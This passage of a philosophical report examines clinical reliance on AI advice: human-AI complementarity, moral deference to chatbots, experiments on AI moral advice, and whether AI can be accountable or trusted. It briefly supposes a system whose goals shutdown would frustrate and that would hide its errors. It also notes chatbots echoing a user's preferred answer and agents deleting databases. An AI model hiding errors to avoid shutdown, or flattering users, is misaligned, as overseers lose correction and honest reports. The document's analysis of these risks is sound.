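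They suggest finding out what the disagreement is about. PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan, whereas Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about bad experiences with blood thinners. Or both may have the same facts but weigh the risks by different standards. Both recommendations may even be cautious, with PE-TER's guarding against another clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding. In that case, better data on clots would not end the disagreement, because the patient would still have to say which danger worries him more.

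Pozzi and colleagues imagine Dr Parker compromising between both views with a short course of blood thinners. But a compromise isn't more likely to be right just because it lies between two recommendations. A short course might expose the patient to a risk of bleeding and still do too little about the clot, so it needs evidence of its own. Pozzi and colleagues' more valuable point is that a disagreement can reveal uncertainty the doctor would otherwise have missed.

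They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. This is persuasive for treatments that involve the patient's values, but less so for a recurring yes-or-no question with a measurable answer, where a hospital can compare procedures and choose one. A doctor working alone at night also needs a default, and if the hospital doesn't provide one, she will probably use whichever procedure is quickest.

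### Do people and AI systems do better together?

The example assumes that doctors follow a procedure exactly, but experiments have measured how people perform with AI in practice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered more than 100 studies that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) summarise the results in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. People with AI often outperformed people alone, but on average they did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. In prediction tasks they did significantly worse than the better of the two, while in creative tasks, such as producing text or images, the effect was positive.

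The invented doctor got roughly this result by siding with herself in a random half of the disagreements. She made 850 correct decisions, more than the 800 she would have made alone but fewer than the system's 900. Explanations and displays of the system's confidence did not reliably help. Ferrario and colleagues list several obstacles, including people's poor sense of their own accuracy and a tendency for the person and the system to make the same errors.

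The comparison doesn't show that people should always defer, because the person is sometimes the better of the two, and a worse joint result may then mean that the system misled her. It also averages across many tasks, so it doesn't show how a procedure such as the rule of disagreement would perform with an independent second doctor. The studies date from 2024 or earlier, when AI systems were weaker, but better systems don't necessarily make joint gains easier. To improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, the doctor has to choose the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. With a system that is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 83%.

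Researchers call a joint result that beats both parties "complementarity". If L stands for the rate of error on a set of cases, a person and a system achieve it when

L(together) < the smaller of L(person) and L(system).

In the example, the doctor's error rate is 20% and the system's is 10%, so weighing the two together is better than following the system alone only if the joint error rate is below 10%. The disagreement rule achieves 7.2%, but it needs a second doctor to decide the cases where the first doctor and the system disagree.

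Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is a poor goal on its own. It only requires a person and a system to do better together than either does alone, so a person who is right 40% of the time and a system that is right 45% of the time achieve it if they are right 50% of the time together. An overall gain can also hide worse results for one group, such as young adults. And because researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers, a doctor can't use it to decide what to do with the patient in front of her.

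They propose using it as one of the reliability indicators in computational reliabilism, a view Durán helped develop. The process that must be reliable is then the person and the system working together under a fixed procedure, rather than the software alone. A patient is justified in accepting the result if that joint process is reliable. A record of gains from joint work is evidence that it is, especially if the gains are large enough to matter and last when the patients change and the software is updated.

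Under this proposal, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a perfect system would be reliable, even though the doctor could not improve on it. An untrained user and a good system might do better together than either would alone and still be unsafe. The other indicators therefore still matter, including whether the task is well defined, whether staff have the right training and whether anyone monitors the results.

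The change of focus is helpful because the man of 82 gets the decision of a doctor who has seen the system's output, and that decision may be better or worse than the output alone. It also makes testing harder, because a hospital has to record the doctor's judgement before she saw the output, the output itself, her final decision and, eventually, which was right.

Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how much work joint gains require, because a procedure that needs long deliberation or constant monitoring may only shift the burden onto its users. The 260 requests for a second opinion are work of this kind. If only one doctor is on duty at night, the hospital can follow the rule only during the day. Patients who arrive at night then get a different process, and the daytime accuracy figures don't apply to them.

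## Do the same grounds hold when the question is a moral one?

The 82-year-old man is now on a ward. During the night he becomes confused and twice pulls out his antibiotic drip. A nurse proposes padded mitts, which would stop him from gripping the tube but also from holding a cup or scratching his nose. The doctor on duty asks a chatbot whether the mitts will keep the drip in, and whether it would be cruel to make him wear them.

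Few people would mind if she took the first answer on trust, provided she had grounds to think such answers were accurate. If she put the mitts on him only because she read "not cruel", many would feel that she had skipped something she should have done herself. Philosophers feel this too, and *A plea for moral deference* quotes them calling it "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

Unease about relying on others for moral answers predates chatbots. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if he takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But if he simply adopts her answer on whether eating meat is wrong, it seems odd, even if she is right. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". Moral deference is believing such a claim because of who said it.

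### Facts and verdicts

Much of the doctor's second question is factual. She may need to know whether mitts frighten confused patients, whether tablets would work as well as the drip, and whether the man would settle if his daughter sat with him. An AI system's suggestion on these points can have a quasi-expert position on the same terms as a forecast. The rest of the question is the verdict on whether the benefit justifies the distress, and whether one may do this to a man who can't agree to it.

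A chatbot's answer may mix fact and moral judgment, and the word "cruel" makes that easy. Philosophers call it a thick term because it both describes and evaluates. "Not cruel" could mean only that most patients tolerate mitts well, which is a fact the doctor can check, or it could mean that the distress is justified, which is a moral judgment.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) separates moral questions from factual ones with an example in which the facts are already known. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more than Sara's. They may know that his parents would be happy to pay and still not know whether it is reasonable to ask. When they ask a friend whose judgement they trust, they want a moral answer, and Sliwa sees nothing wrong with accepting it.

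Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, objects that people in such stories mostly want facts, or reassurance about a decision they have half made. That is probably true of many real conversations, including those with chatbots. But the objection doesn't answer Sliwa, who already assumes that the couple know how his parents would react.

### What deference leaves out

Hills's main objection to deference is that it doesn't give you moral understanding. On her account, understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow someone's explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. A doctor who takes "not cruel" on trust may know that the mitts are acceptable tonight. But if a patient who is angry but not confused pulls out her drip next week, the doctor can't tell from that knowledge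 whether the same answer applies. These abilities come with practice, so the doctor can't gain them just by being told the answer.

Hills also thinks deference deprives an action of moral worth. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make it right.

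How much this counts against asking for a verdict is a separate question. Hills accepts that some people should defer, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who can. She also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only the most blatant cases. Jones thinks he should take women's word about what is sexist. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts Hills's claim that testimony yields at best knowledge, but argues that this makes deference less than ideal, not bad.

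That reply seems right about a single night. The man in the mitts has a much greater interest in whether the doctor reaches the right answer than in the moral worth of how she reaches it. Hills's argument is stronger over a career, because a doctor who always asks for the verdict will get little practice for the cases where she has no adviser.

Sliwa later went further in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, arguing that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, a nurse who has herself been held down in a hospital bed may understand something about the mitts that a fluent explanation doesn't convey. A language model has no such experience, though it can draw on many written accounts of being restrained.

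A chatbot has an advantage over a system that outputs only "cruel" or "not cruel" because it will give reasons when asked. If the doctor weighs those reasons and finds them good, she is taking advice, which Hills does not object to.

### Who checks the moral adviser?

The hospital can check the admission model by counting patients who came back ill, but it is hard to say what it would count to check a moral adviser. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) take this point from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. In most fields we measure experts by how well they achieve the field's ends, but in ethics people disagree about the ends themselves. This weakens most of the evidence that Goldman recommends to novices, because track records, qualifications and agreement among experts all depend on some way of telling who gets things right.

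Bina and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 philosophers in almost 100 countries and found that most believed in moral expertise. Almost half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills in moral matters and better knowledge of what is right in particular situations. The respondents were judging their own profession, so their answers may be biased.

*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) presents doubt about moral experts as a puzzle for those who believe in moral facts, without concluding that there are no such experts. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. The missing check doesn't favour relying on oneself either. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) reads McGrath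 as arguing that we can't rank our own moral judgement above that of people who disagree with us. According to Phillips's (2020) review, *Moral Knowledge*, her later book works from the hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in all the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and it includes a chapter on getting it from others.

Sliwa gives two ordinary reasons for thinking someone else is better placed to judge a moral question. The first is bias. Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, and she suspects that she makes excuses for them. She doesn't know how much to correct for this, so she asks somebody who isn't their friend. The second is skill. Some people are better at noticing that a remark is rude or an arrangement unfair, much as an experienced radiologist sees more in an X-ray.

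The doctor has Susan's problem. She is tired, the man has woken the whole ward, and "not cruel" is the answer that would let her get on with her work. The chatbot isn't tired, but it may pick up her preference from her wording and agree with it. She should ask again as if she opposed the mitts, and ignore the verdict if it changes. The chatbot's skill is harder to establish, because that again raises the question of its track record.

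David Enoch, whom Dowding quotes at length, answers that one can have a record of a sort. Enoch imagines that whenever a war breaks out in the Middle East, he at first finds his country's side justified. Within a few weeks he becomes much more critical of the war and ashamed of his earlier view. His colleague Alon makes those criticisms from the first day. Then another war begins. It seems justified to Enoch, but Alon says it isn't, and Enoch must cast the deciding vote on funding it. He thinks he should vote as Alon would, because relying on his own judgement would expose other people to a needless risk of being wronged.

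Dowding agrees about the vote but not the reason, arguing that the only evidence that Alon was right is that Enoch later came to agree with him. This shows that Alon stayed calm and can predict what Enoch will think once he calms down, but it doesn't show that Alon has superior moral knowledge. Dowding describes the evidence fairly, but the argument seems to leave Enoch with most of what he wanted. Enoch has reasons to prefer his later judgement, since he makes it with less patriotic emotion, and he has to vote before he reaches it.

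A hospital could keep a similar record for an AI adviser by entering fifty past ethical disputes, sealing the outputs, having its ethics committee deliberate on each case, and then comparing the two sets of verdicts. If they nearly always matched, a doctor deciding alone at night would have some reason to follow the system as a forecast of the committee's conclusion. Like the Dutch model's score, the result would measure agreement with particular people, so a system that shared the committee's blind spots would score well. Sealing the outputs matters because, as Dowding says, the later judgement has to be independent of the advice. If the committee read the system's verdicts first, its agreement might only show that they were persuasive.

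### What "reliable" could mean

Whether such a record shows reliability or only conformity depends on what moral claims are about. That is the subject of metaethics, and "reliable" means different things under its main positions.

| If moral truths are | A reliable adviser's verdicts | A hospital could test this by |
|---|---|---|
| independent of what anyone thinks | are mostly true | comparing them with people's own moral judgements, most safely where nobody disagrees |
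| constructed by reasoning or agreement | match what the right procedure would produce | carrying out the procedure and comparing |
| non-existent | cannot be true, but can fit the facts and the user's values | checking the facts and asking the user after reflection |

Prabhpal Singh defines moral realism as the view that moral statements can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. For a realist, an AI adviser could be reliable in the ordinary sense even if nobody could show it, like Alston's atlas that nobody opens. The difficulty is getting evidence that the adviser is reliable. Testers could start with cases everyone is sure of, such as torturing someone for fun, and a wrong answer there would be a defeater for trusting the adviser's other answers. But right answers there would show little about harder cases such as the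 mitts.

On the second view, a moral claim is true if people would accept it after reasoning well, or under terms they could all agree to. This makes testing easier, because one can examine how a judge reasons without first deciding which moral theory is correct. Bina and colleagues describe Schaefer and Savulescu's list of what makes a judge reliable, which includes reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the relevant facts, being open to changing her mind, understanding other people's points of view and avoiding bias. An AI system could be tested on several of these. But where people's actual agreement matters, a forecast can't replace it. For example, the residents of a care home would still need to vote on a rule about restraints even if a model could correctly predict the result.

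If there are no moral truths, no moral verdict can be right. Hills points out that someone who believes this, and who also believes that no moral belief is better justified than another, should stop making moral judgements altogether rather than make up their own mind. People who hold that moral claims express attitudes or the acceptance of norms can still leave room for advice. Sliwa quotes Allan Gibbard, who thinks that, under the right conditions, if another person independently finds a norm credible, that counts in favour of my accepting it. It is doubtful whether a language model finds anything credible in Gibbard's sense, and if it does, it may not do so independently of the people whose writing it learned from.

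Some simpler services are useful on all three views, such as finding inconsistencies. In an example that Bina and colleagues take from Schaefer and Savulescu, a voter thinks that all corrupt politicians should be punished, however mild the corruption, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he shouldn't be punished. Software can point out that these beliefs are inconsistent and leave her to decide which to give up. It can also supply facts and mention things the user has overlooked. If the chatbot's output reminds the doctor that a man in mitts can't reach his water, she can see for herself that this matters.

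Correcting someone's bias can involve taking a moral position. Calling Susan biased towards her friends, for example, assumes that friendship shouldn't count here, which is a moral view. An adviser can avoid taking sides only by pointing out where she departs from standards she accepts.

### Three kinds of adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) designed an adviser around the user's own standards. They start from small failures, such as when someone wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin go. Their software would collect such facts and work out which option best fits the values the user has entered. It could also question users who have no worked-out moral theory and infer rules from their answers. Its advice is always conditional, so "you ought to go to that restaurant" means "if these are your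 principles, you ought to go to that restaurant".

Because of that condition, the design doesn't depend on any view about moral truth, and its reliability is at least partly measurable. The advice may still surprise the user. Someone who enters strict utilitarian principles might be told to give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because she then has to revise her principles or her intuitions, or settle on a milder option, such as giving away a third. They call the resulting balance "reflective equilibrium".

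They admit that the software would serve a psychopath's values as efficiently as a saint's, so they add "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would help set. This is sensible, but someone then has to issue moral verdicts after all. The design also helps least with the doctor's main problem. She knows she cares about both the man's dignity and his infection, but she is asking because she doesn't know how to weigh them against each other. If the system infers a weighting from her past answers, it may only reproduce habits she fell into when she was tired.

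Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant instead. It would ask for evidence, clarify concepts and test the user's logic, but leave the conclusion to the user. It might ask the doctor what she means by "cruel", whether she would use mitts on a patient who could object, and what would make her take them off. Answering such questions exercises the abilities on Hills's list. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that scholars who see moral reasoning as adaptive want such systems to encourage reflection rather than act as moral arbiters.

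Questions take time, though, and they may not help Peter, who can't see the relevant features even when he looks. They can also steer the doctor without looking like advice. "Have you thought about how frightened he will be?" favors one decision, and "Have you thought about sepsis?" favors the other. A Socratic assistant therefore needs testing for slant as much as the others do.

A system that issues verdicts is the quickest to use but needs the most justification, because the user has to believe that it is good at moral judgement and not only at facts or logic. The case for using one is strongest in situations like Sliwa's and Enoch's examples, when the decision can't wait and the user has particular reasons to distrust her own judgement. An ordinary chatbot can do all three jobs, depending on how the request is worded. The doctor gets a verdict if she asks "Would it be cruel?", but she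 could instead ask what she is overlooking.

### What people do with moral advice from AI

Experiments have tested whether people assess the reasons in such advice or simply adopt its conclusion. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in the United Kingdom that used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one scenario, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online.

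In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice, and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). Everyone received advice, so this study can't show how far either kind moved people from what they would have said without it.

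The second study fixed that by asking 490 people for their answer before and after the advice. They first tried a system called AdviceAI, which gave half of them absurd advice. One participant who asked about lazy teammates was told to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version far lower. Then everyone saw competent advice on the laptop or on a similar dilemma about a used car. On average, answers moved by 18.5 points. In the statistical model, selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been good and 29 when it had been absurd, a difference that could easily be chance. A bad record, which ought to be a defeater, apparently didn't make people discount the advice.

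In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice, with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Ridiculous reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer as long as the advice seems good enough and contains no obvious warning sign. They mention a similar result in a 2026 study by Krügel et al., which used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. ChatGPT's recommendation was no more persuasive with a justification than without one.

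Deference is a plausible explanation, but the third study doesn't rule out that participants thought again about a reason they already had. The advice without reasons repeated the story, including the higher price, and the extra $100 is the main reason for selling online. A group that reread the story without any recommendation would have helped separate the two explanations.

Four studies in Wolff's (2026) dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. In the first, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to respect moral rules shifted choices, while advice to produce the best outcome had little effect. In the second, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice influenced decisions. In the third, participants saw AI and human advice together. When the two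 conflicted, participants chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it.

The fourth study is closest to the situation of a doctor who already has a view. Participants made a decision, received advice from an AI system or a person, and then decided again. They kept their first decision substantially less often when the advice opposed it, especially in everyday dilemmas and when they had first chosen the best outcome over a moral rule. Those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds. So if a doctor had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's output, as Kempt and Nagel suggest for diagnoses, there would be a record of her own judgement, but the output might still change it.

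All these participants judged written dilemmas, so their answers could not harm anyone. Doctors might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

People also rate AI moral advice highly. In research by Dillion et al. (2025), cited by Landes and colleagues, people judged a language model's advice more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Dillion et al. call this "perceived" moral expertise. The qualification matters because ratings can largely reflect which conclusion the raters approve of. In the first British study, participants gave altruistic advice an average of 78.9 out of 100 for quality and selfish advice 39.2, although the same model had written both in the same style. A high rating is some evidence that the advice is good if the raters are good judges of moral questions, but then they have less need of the adviser. Otherwise,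 it mainly shows that the advice suits them.

Persuasiveness is even weaker evidence of moral expertise. GPT-4o argued both for keeping the promise to the uncle and for breaking it, and each argument moved people toward its conclusion. If the question has a single right answer, at least one of those conclusions was wrong. By Goldman's test, a sign of expertise has to be more likely when the adviser is right than when it is wrong. In the second study, the selfish advice to break the promise changed answers by 22.2 points, and the altruistic advice to keep it changed them by 14.8. Anyone who treated persuasiveness as a sign of moral expertise would have to conclude that the model showed more of it when it recommended breaking the promise.

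## Can an AI system answer for its own suggestions?

Suppose the doctor reads "not cruel" and puts the mitts on the man. In the morning his daughter finds him thirsty and frightened, with red marks on his wrists, and wants to know why. If somebody types her complaint into the chatbot, the reply will probably be better than what some people manage at a review meeting, with several reasons, an apology for not mentioning that he couldn't reach his water, and a new suggestion.

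On Smith's account, being answerable for something means being open to the demand to justify it. The chatbot's reply looks like a response to that demand, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the first answer. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on a discussion forum, suggests why such replies are confusing. Before language models, anything that could reason could also bear responsibility, so a test for one served as a test for the other. The post argues that this no longer holds, because language models can reason but can't make amends, be penalised or be compelled to do anything.

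### What the apology lacks

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, mentions the widely discussed idea that a speaker who asserts a claim is committed to its being true or justified. If a doctor tells a patient's daughter that mitts are safe, the daughter can hold the doctor to that claim a week later. A chatbot that starts each conversation without a record of the last can answer on Monday that the mitts are not cruel and on Tuesday that they are. Even if it withdraws an answer in one conversation, it can give the same answer on another ward that night.

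Engineers can fix much of this inconsistency by storing the system's outputs and making it check new ones against them. That makes the outputs consistent, as a printed leaflet is, but a commitment also has to bind someone. With a chatbot it isn't clear what would be bound, since the same model runs in thousands of conversations at once and the developer may replace it overnight under the same name. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots are a more convincing case of responsibility gaps than autonomous weapons, because the supposed gaps with weapons may just be accidents. When a chatbot answers "not cruel", the answer has the form of an assurance, though perhaps nobody gave one. Sparrow et al. also warn of the opposite danger, that people may have to answer for claims they never asserted.

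Control over one's conduct is partly a matter of degree. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, use a minimal definition of agency, on which an agent has many inputs and many possible responses, and controls which response it gives to which input. Some philosophers define moral accountability almost as minimally, as the capacity to change one's behaviour to correct a wrong. Dorsch and Deroy test that definition on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls alleging that a child is being mistreated. The score tends to rise with the number of allegations, even when the calls come from parents in a custody dispute who keep reporting each other. If the tool learned to discount such calls, it would have corrected a mistake with moral consequences, but Dorsch and Deroy argue that this would make it only more reliable, not morally accountable.

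Whether an AI system can answer for its suggestions depends partly on whether it changes them for good reasons. A chatbot that withdraws "not cruel" when the daughter mentions the water might also have withdrawn it if she had said that mitts bring bad luck. Testers could check by entering valid and invalid objections and counting how often each kind changes the answer. Even a system that passed this test usually couldn't apply the lesson to other patients, because the developer decides whether to retrain it and the hospital decides whether to keep it. Giving a system more power doesn't solve this problem. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe AI agents that delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and some of their mistakes can't be undone.

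Dorsch and Deroy think the main thing AI systems lack is moral understanding. They argue that being morally trustworthy means doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires following norms and not only rules. They take this distinction from Allan Gibbard, who holds that a creature follows a norm if it either feels moved to act on it or understands it as a norm. Two dogs meeting on neutral ground feel moved to go through a ritual they never decided on. A child who won't steal because stealing is wrong understands the norm. Jupiter moves according to the laws of physics without feeling or understanding them, and Dorsch and Deroy place AI systems closer to Jupiter.

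They argue more convincingly that an AI system can't feel than that it can't grasp reasons. They tie emotion to a body that has to regulate itself to survive, which software lacks, though they allow that someone with a different theory of emotion might accept a substitute. But a current chatbot can explain the difference between a hospital's rule about restraints and the reason for the rule, say when the rule would be wrong, and apply the reason to a new patient. Those are most of the abilities on Hills's list. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether they amount to understanding or only look like it, so it would be unwise to rest the case against an answerable AI system on this point alone.

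Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences for the actor. People at a review meeting can ask for the chatbot to be retrained, restricted or switched off. Any of these might prevent another mistake, but they would not punish the chatbot, just as a recall does not punish a drug. The chatbot has no salary, licence or savings to lose, and there is no good evidence that being switched off matters to it. Engineers might one day build a system with goals that a shutdown would frustrate, so that the threat of shutdown influenced its behaviour. This might not help the hospital, because the system would then also have a reason to hide its errors. Doctors have that reason too, but hospitals have long experience of dealing with it in doctors.

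Making amends takes more than the right words, and the system gave up nothing by apologising in the transcript. A system connected to the ward's software could do better, for example by scheduling hourly checks on the man and booking a meeting for his daughter, but it would be using the hospital's money and the nurses' time with the hospital's permission. The hospital could also authorise the system to send apologies on its behalf, but these would be the hospital's apologies, just as a letter signed by a clerk for the hospital is the hospital's letter.

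### The argument from trust

Several philosophers argue that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because trust requires someone we can hold responsible, and we can't hold an AI system responsible.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He compares three accounts of trust. All of them require that the person trusting has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to its actions. A "rational" account requires nothing more and treats trust as a prediction. An "affective" account adds that the other party acts from good will, and a "normative" account adds that it acts from a commitment to what it ought to do. On these last two accounts, a failure can be a betrayal. AI systems can satisfy only the rational account,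 which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust. He thinks the word matters because calling a system trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, draws the same distinction between trust and reliance but is more worried about the relationship between patient and doctor. He argues that if patients have to rely on AI systems for medical decisions, there may be less trust in the clinic. According to Nickel, this worry hardly depends on whether anyone can truly trust a machine, because an AI system that is better at diagnosis could displace the doctor's authority either way.

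*Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users, who are the ones responsible. Koskinen explains why this view may not work in science. No member of a large research team can vouch for everything the team reports, so each relies on colleagues whose work they couldn't check. Trusting an instrument used to mean trusting someone who understood how it worked and could take responsibility for it, just as trusting a bridge means trusting its engineers. But Koskinen argues that when no human can follow how an AI system works, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it, so relying on the system no longer amounts to trusting a person.

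One of Koskinen's examples is a small, psychedelic sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When it appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the scene a toaster, whatever else is there. Nobody fully knows why it works, including the people who build classifiers. Koskinen also considers treating the scientist and the system as a single agent, for which the scientist answers. One version of this idea requires the scientist to be able to monitor what the system is doing, which its opacity prevents. Another version drops that requirement, but then the scientist is answering for something she can't follow.

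Koskinen's argument works best against the demand for *full* responsibility, which may be too high. Doctors have prescribed drugs responsibly for decades without knowing how the drugs worked, because someone had tested them and could defend the tests. An engineer can likewise take responsibility for testing a classifier on altered photographs and warning users about what she found. Hidden values remain a smaller but real difficulty, which Koskinen also raises, because a trained system may balance two risks in a way that nobody chose.

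Mizrahi extends the argument from trust to authority, claiming that language models can't be epistemic authorities worthy of our respect if they can't take responsibility for their outputs. This would be a serious problem for the quasi-expert position if "respect" meant giving an output weight as evidence. But the bankrupt company's forecasts were still evidence, even though the company could no longer answer for them. Hauswald's proposal, which Mizrahi is attacking, also makes reliability the standard. In that proposal, deferring to a language model means taking its outputs as signs of the truth, and they are suitable signs if they are reliably related to it.

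Mizrahi may use "respect" to mean an attitude we owe only to those who can answer for what they tell us. If so, he is probably right about AI systems, but the doctor can accept his conclusion and still give a well-tested output as much weight as before.

### Which step do the critics reject?

Most critics reject the claim that trust needs a party who can bear responsibility. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley that one can discuss trust in medical AI without assuming that trust is a relation between humans. Their "simple" trust is the thin kind, in which a doctor relies on a system while checking it less. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* argues that Ryan applies expectations from human relationships to a very different setting without defending this. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, points to at least one philosophical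 account of trust between agents that medical AI might satisfy.

These replies show that the word "trust" has a use that fits machines. But simple trust creates no obligation for anyone else. Nickel observes that a doctor who trusts in this way can blame only herself if it turns out badly, which might suit a company selling the software.

Nickel defends a richer kind of trust. Suppose a doctor used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient needed some treatment, and now decides largely on a colour-coded risk score. She has given the software some of her discretion, which is the authority to settle questions that no rule settles in advance. She did so because she expects it to do well and because doing well is its purpose. Nickel argues that this places a moral obligation on the people who designed and installed the software, not on the software itself, because they invited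 her to rely on it. She needn't know who they are, just as someone in quarantine can trust whoever brings the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several.

Nickel therefore agrees with Ryan about who is responsible but disagrees about whether trust in the software hides that responsibility. He suspects that any confusion comes mainly from the number of people involved. On his account, the doctor should also check which question she is handing over, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether she knows those reasons, and whether the handover has proper limits. If managers secretly use the same tool to compare doctors' performance, her trust in it is unsound even when its forecasts are accurate.

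Simion and Kelp go further and argue that an AI system can itself be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* reports their view that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. It has a design function, which its makers intended, and may acquire another from a history of performing successfully. A system strongly disposed to fulfil both functions is as trustworthy as it can be. Good will can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't necessary.

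This account explains why people can hold a system to a standard, and not just predict that it will probably work. The admission model *ought* to identify patients who need a bed, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with it. But a knife also ought to cut, and we can call a blunt knife defective without blaming it. The account also seems to depend on the function being a good one. A model designed to keep beds empty could perform its function perfectly while sending ill people home. The daughter of one of those patients would want to question the people who chose the function, since the model worked as designed.

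Dorsch and Deroy accept the argument from trust but deny that its conclusion is a problem. Their example of trust without reliability is asking your partner, who has never cut hair, to cut yours. You have no record to tell you whether the result will be good, so you count on your partner's character instead. With a tested system, you can go by its record. A screener using the Allegheny tool needs to know when to follow the score, and replacing the tool with a morally perfect person wouldn't help her tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. A published measure of how often the scores are right would be more useful to her. Dorsch and Deroy therefore recommend that scientists and officials write "reliable" wherever "trustworthy" adds nothing. They think the choice of word matters because the wrong one spreads false beliefs about what the systems are.

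This argument is persuasive for the screener, but it is explicitly limited to systems that someone can test against known right answers, so it covers the admission model much better than it covers "not cruel". It also leaves out the family. Wrongly investigated parents are not deciding how far to rely on a score, and an accuracy figure doesn't address their complaint.

| Position | What it says about the argument from trust | Who has to answer for a bad suggestion |
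|---|---|---|
| Ryan | Accepts it | The people who develop and use the system |
| Ferrario, Loi and Viganò | Denies that trust needs a responsible party | On Nickel's reading, the doctor who stopped checking |
| Nickel | Denies that the thing trusted must itself bear the responsibility | The people who invited the doctor to rely on it |
| Simion and Kelp | Denies that trustworthiness needs more than fulfilling obligations, which functions can supply | Function alone doesn't settle this |
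| Dorsch and Deroy | Accepts it, and holds that reliability is enough for the user | Reliability doesn't settle this |

None of the replies requires an AI system that can take responsibility, so a reader who accepts any of them still has to find someone for the daughter to talk to. The dispute matters little to some clinicians. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* reports interviews with obstetricians and midwives who would use AI readings of a baby's heart rate if the readings were reliable, and who expected to keep the authority themselves.

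### Companies answer without feelings

People regularly hold companies to account, even though a company has no emotions and no body to look after. This counts against the view that an AI system can't answer for its suggestions because it doesn't feel anything.

A company has some form of everything the chatbot lacks. Its contracts still bind it after the people who signed them have left. Its board can change what it does, its staff can understand what it did wrong, it has money and customers to lose, and it can apologise and pay compensation from its own funds. When a court or committee wants an explanation, the company has to send an officer with the authority to give one.

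When a company answers for a decision, "the company" is more than shorthand for its officers. Suppose three directors have agreed to sell a chatbot only if it is both safe and useful. One thinks it is safe but useless, another thinks it is useful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and useful. If they vote on each question separately, a majority finds it safe and a majority finds it useful, so the company sells it even though two of the three directors believe it shouldn't. Neither of those two could justify the sale from her own opinions, but the board can explain how the company reached its position and can reverse it.

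The comparison therefore removes one objection to answerable AI systems, because it shows that an entity can be accountable in Bovens's sense without feelings of its own. But it also shows that a company's accountability depends on having a person at each point who can change what the company does. That person and the company's owners stand to lose something if it doesn't change. The question is whether an AI system could have an equivalent.

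### Insurance and legal personhood

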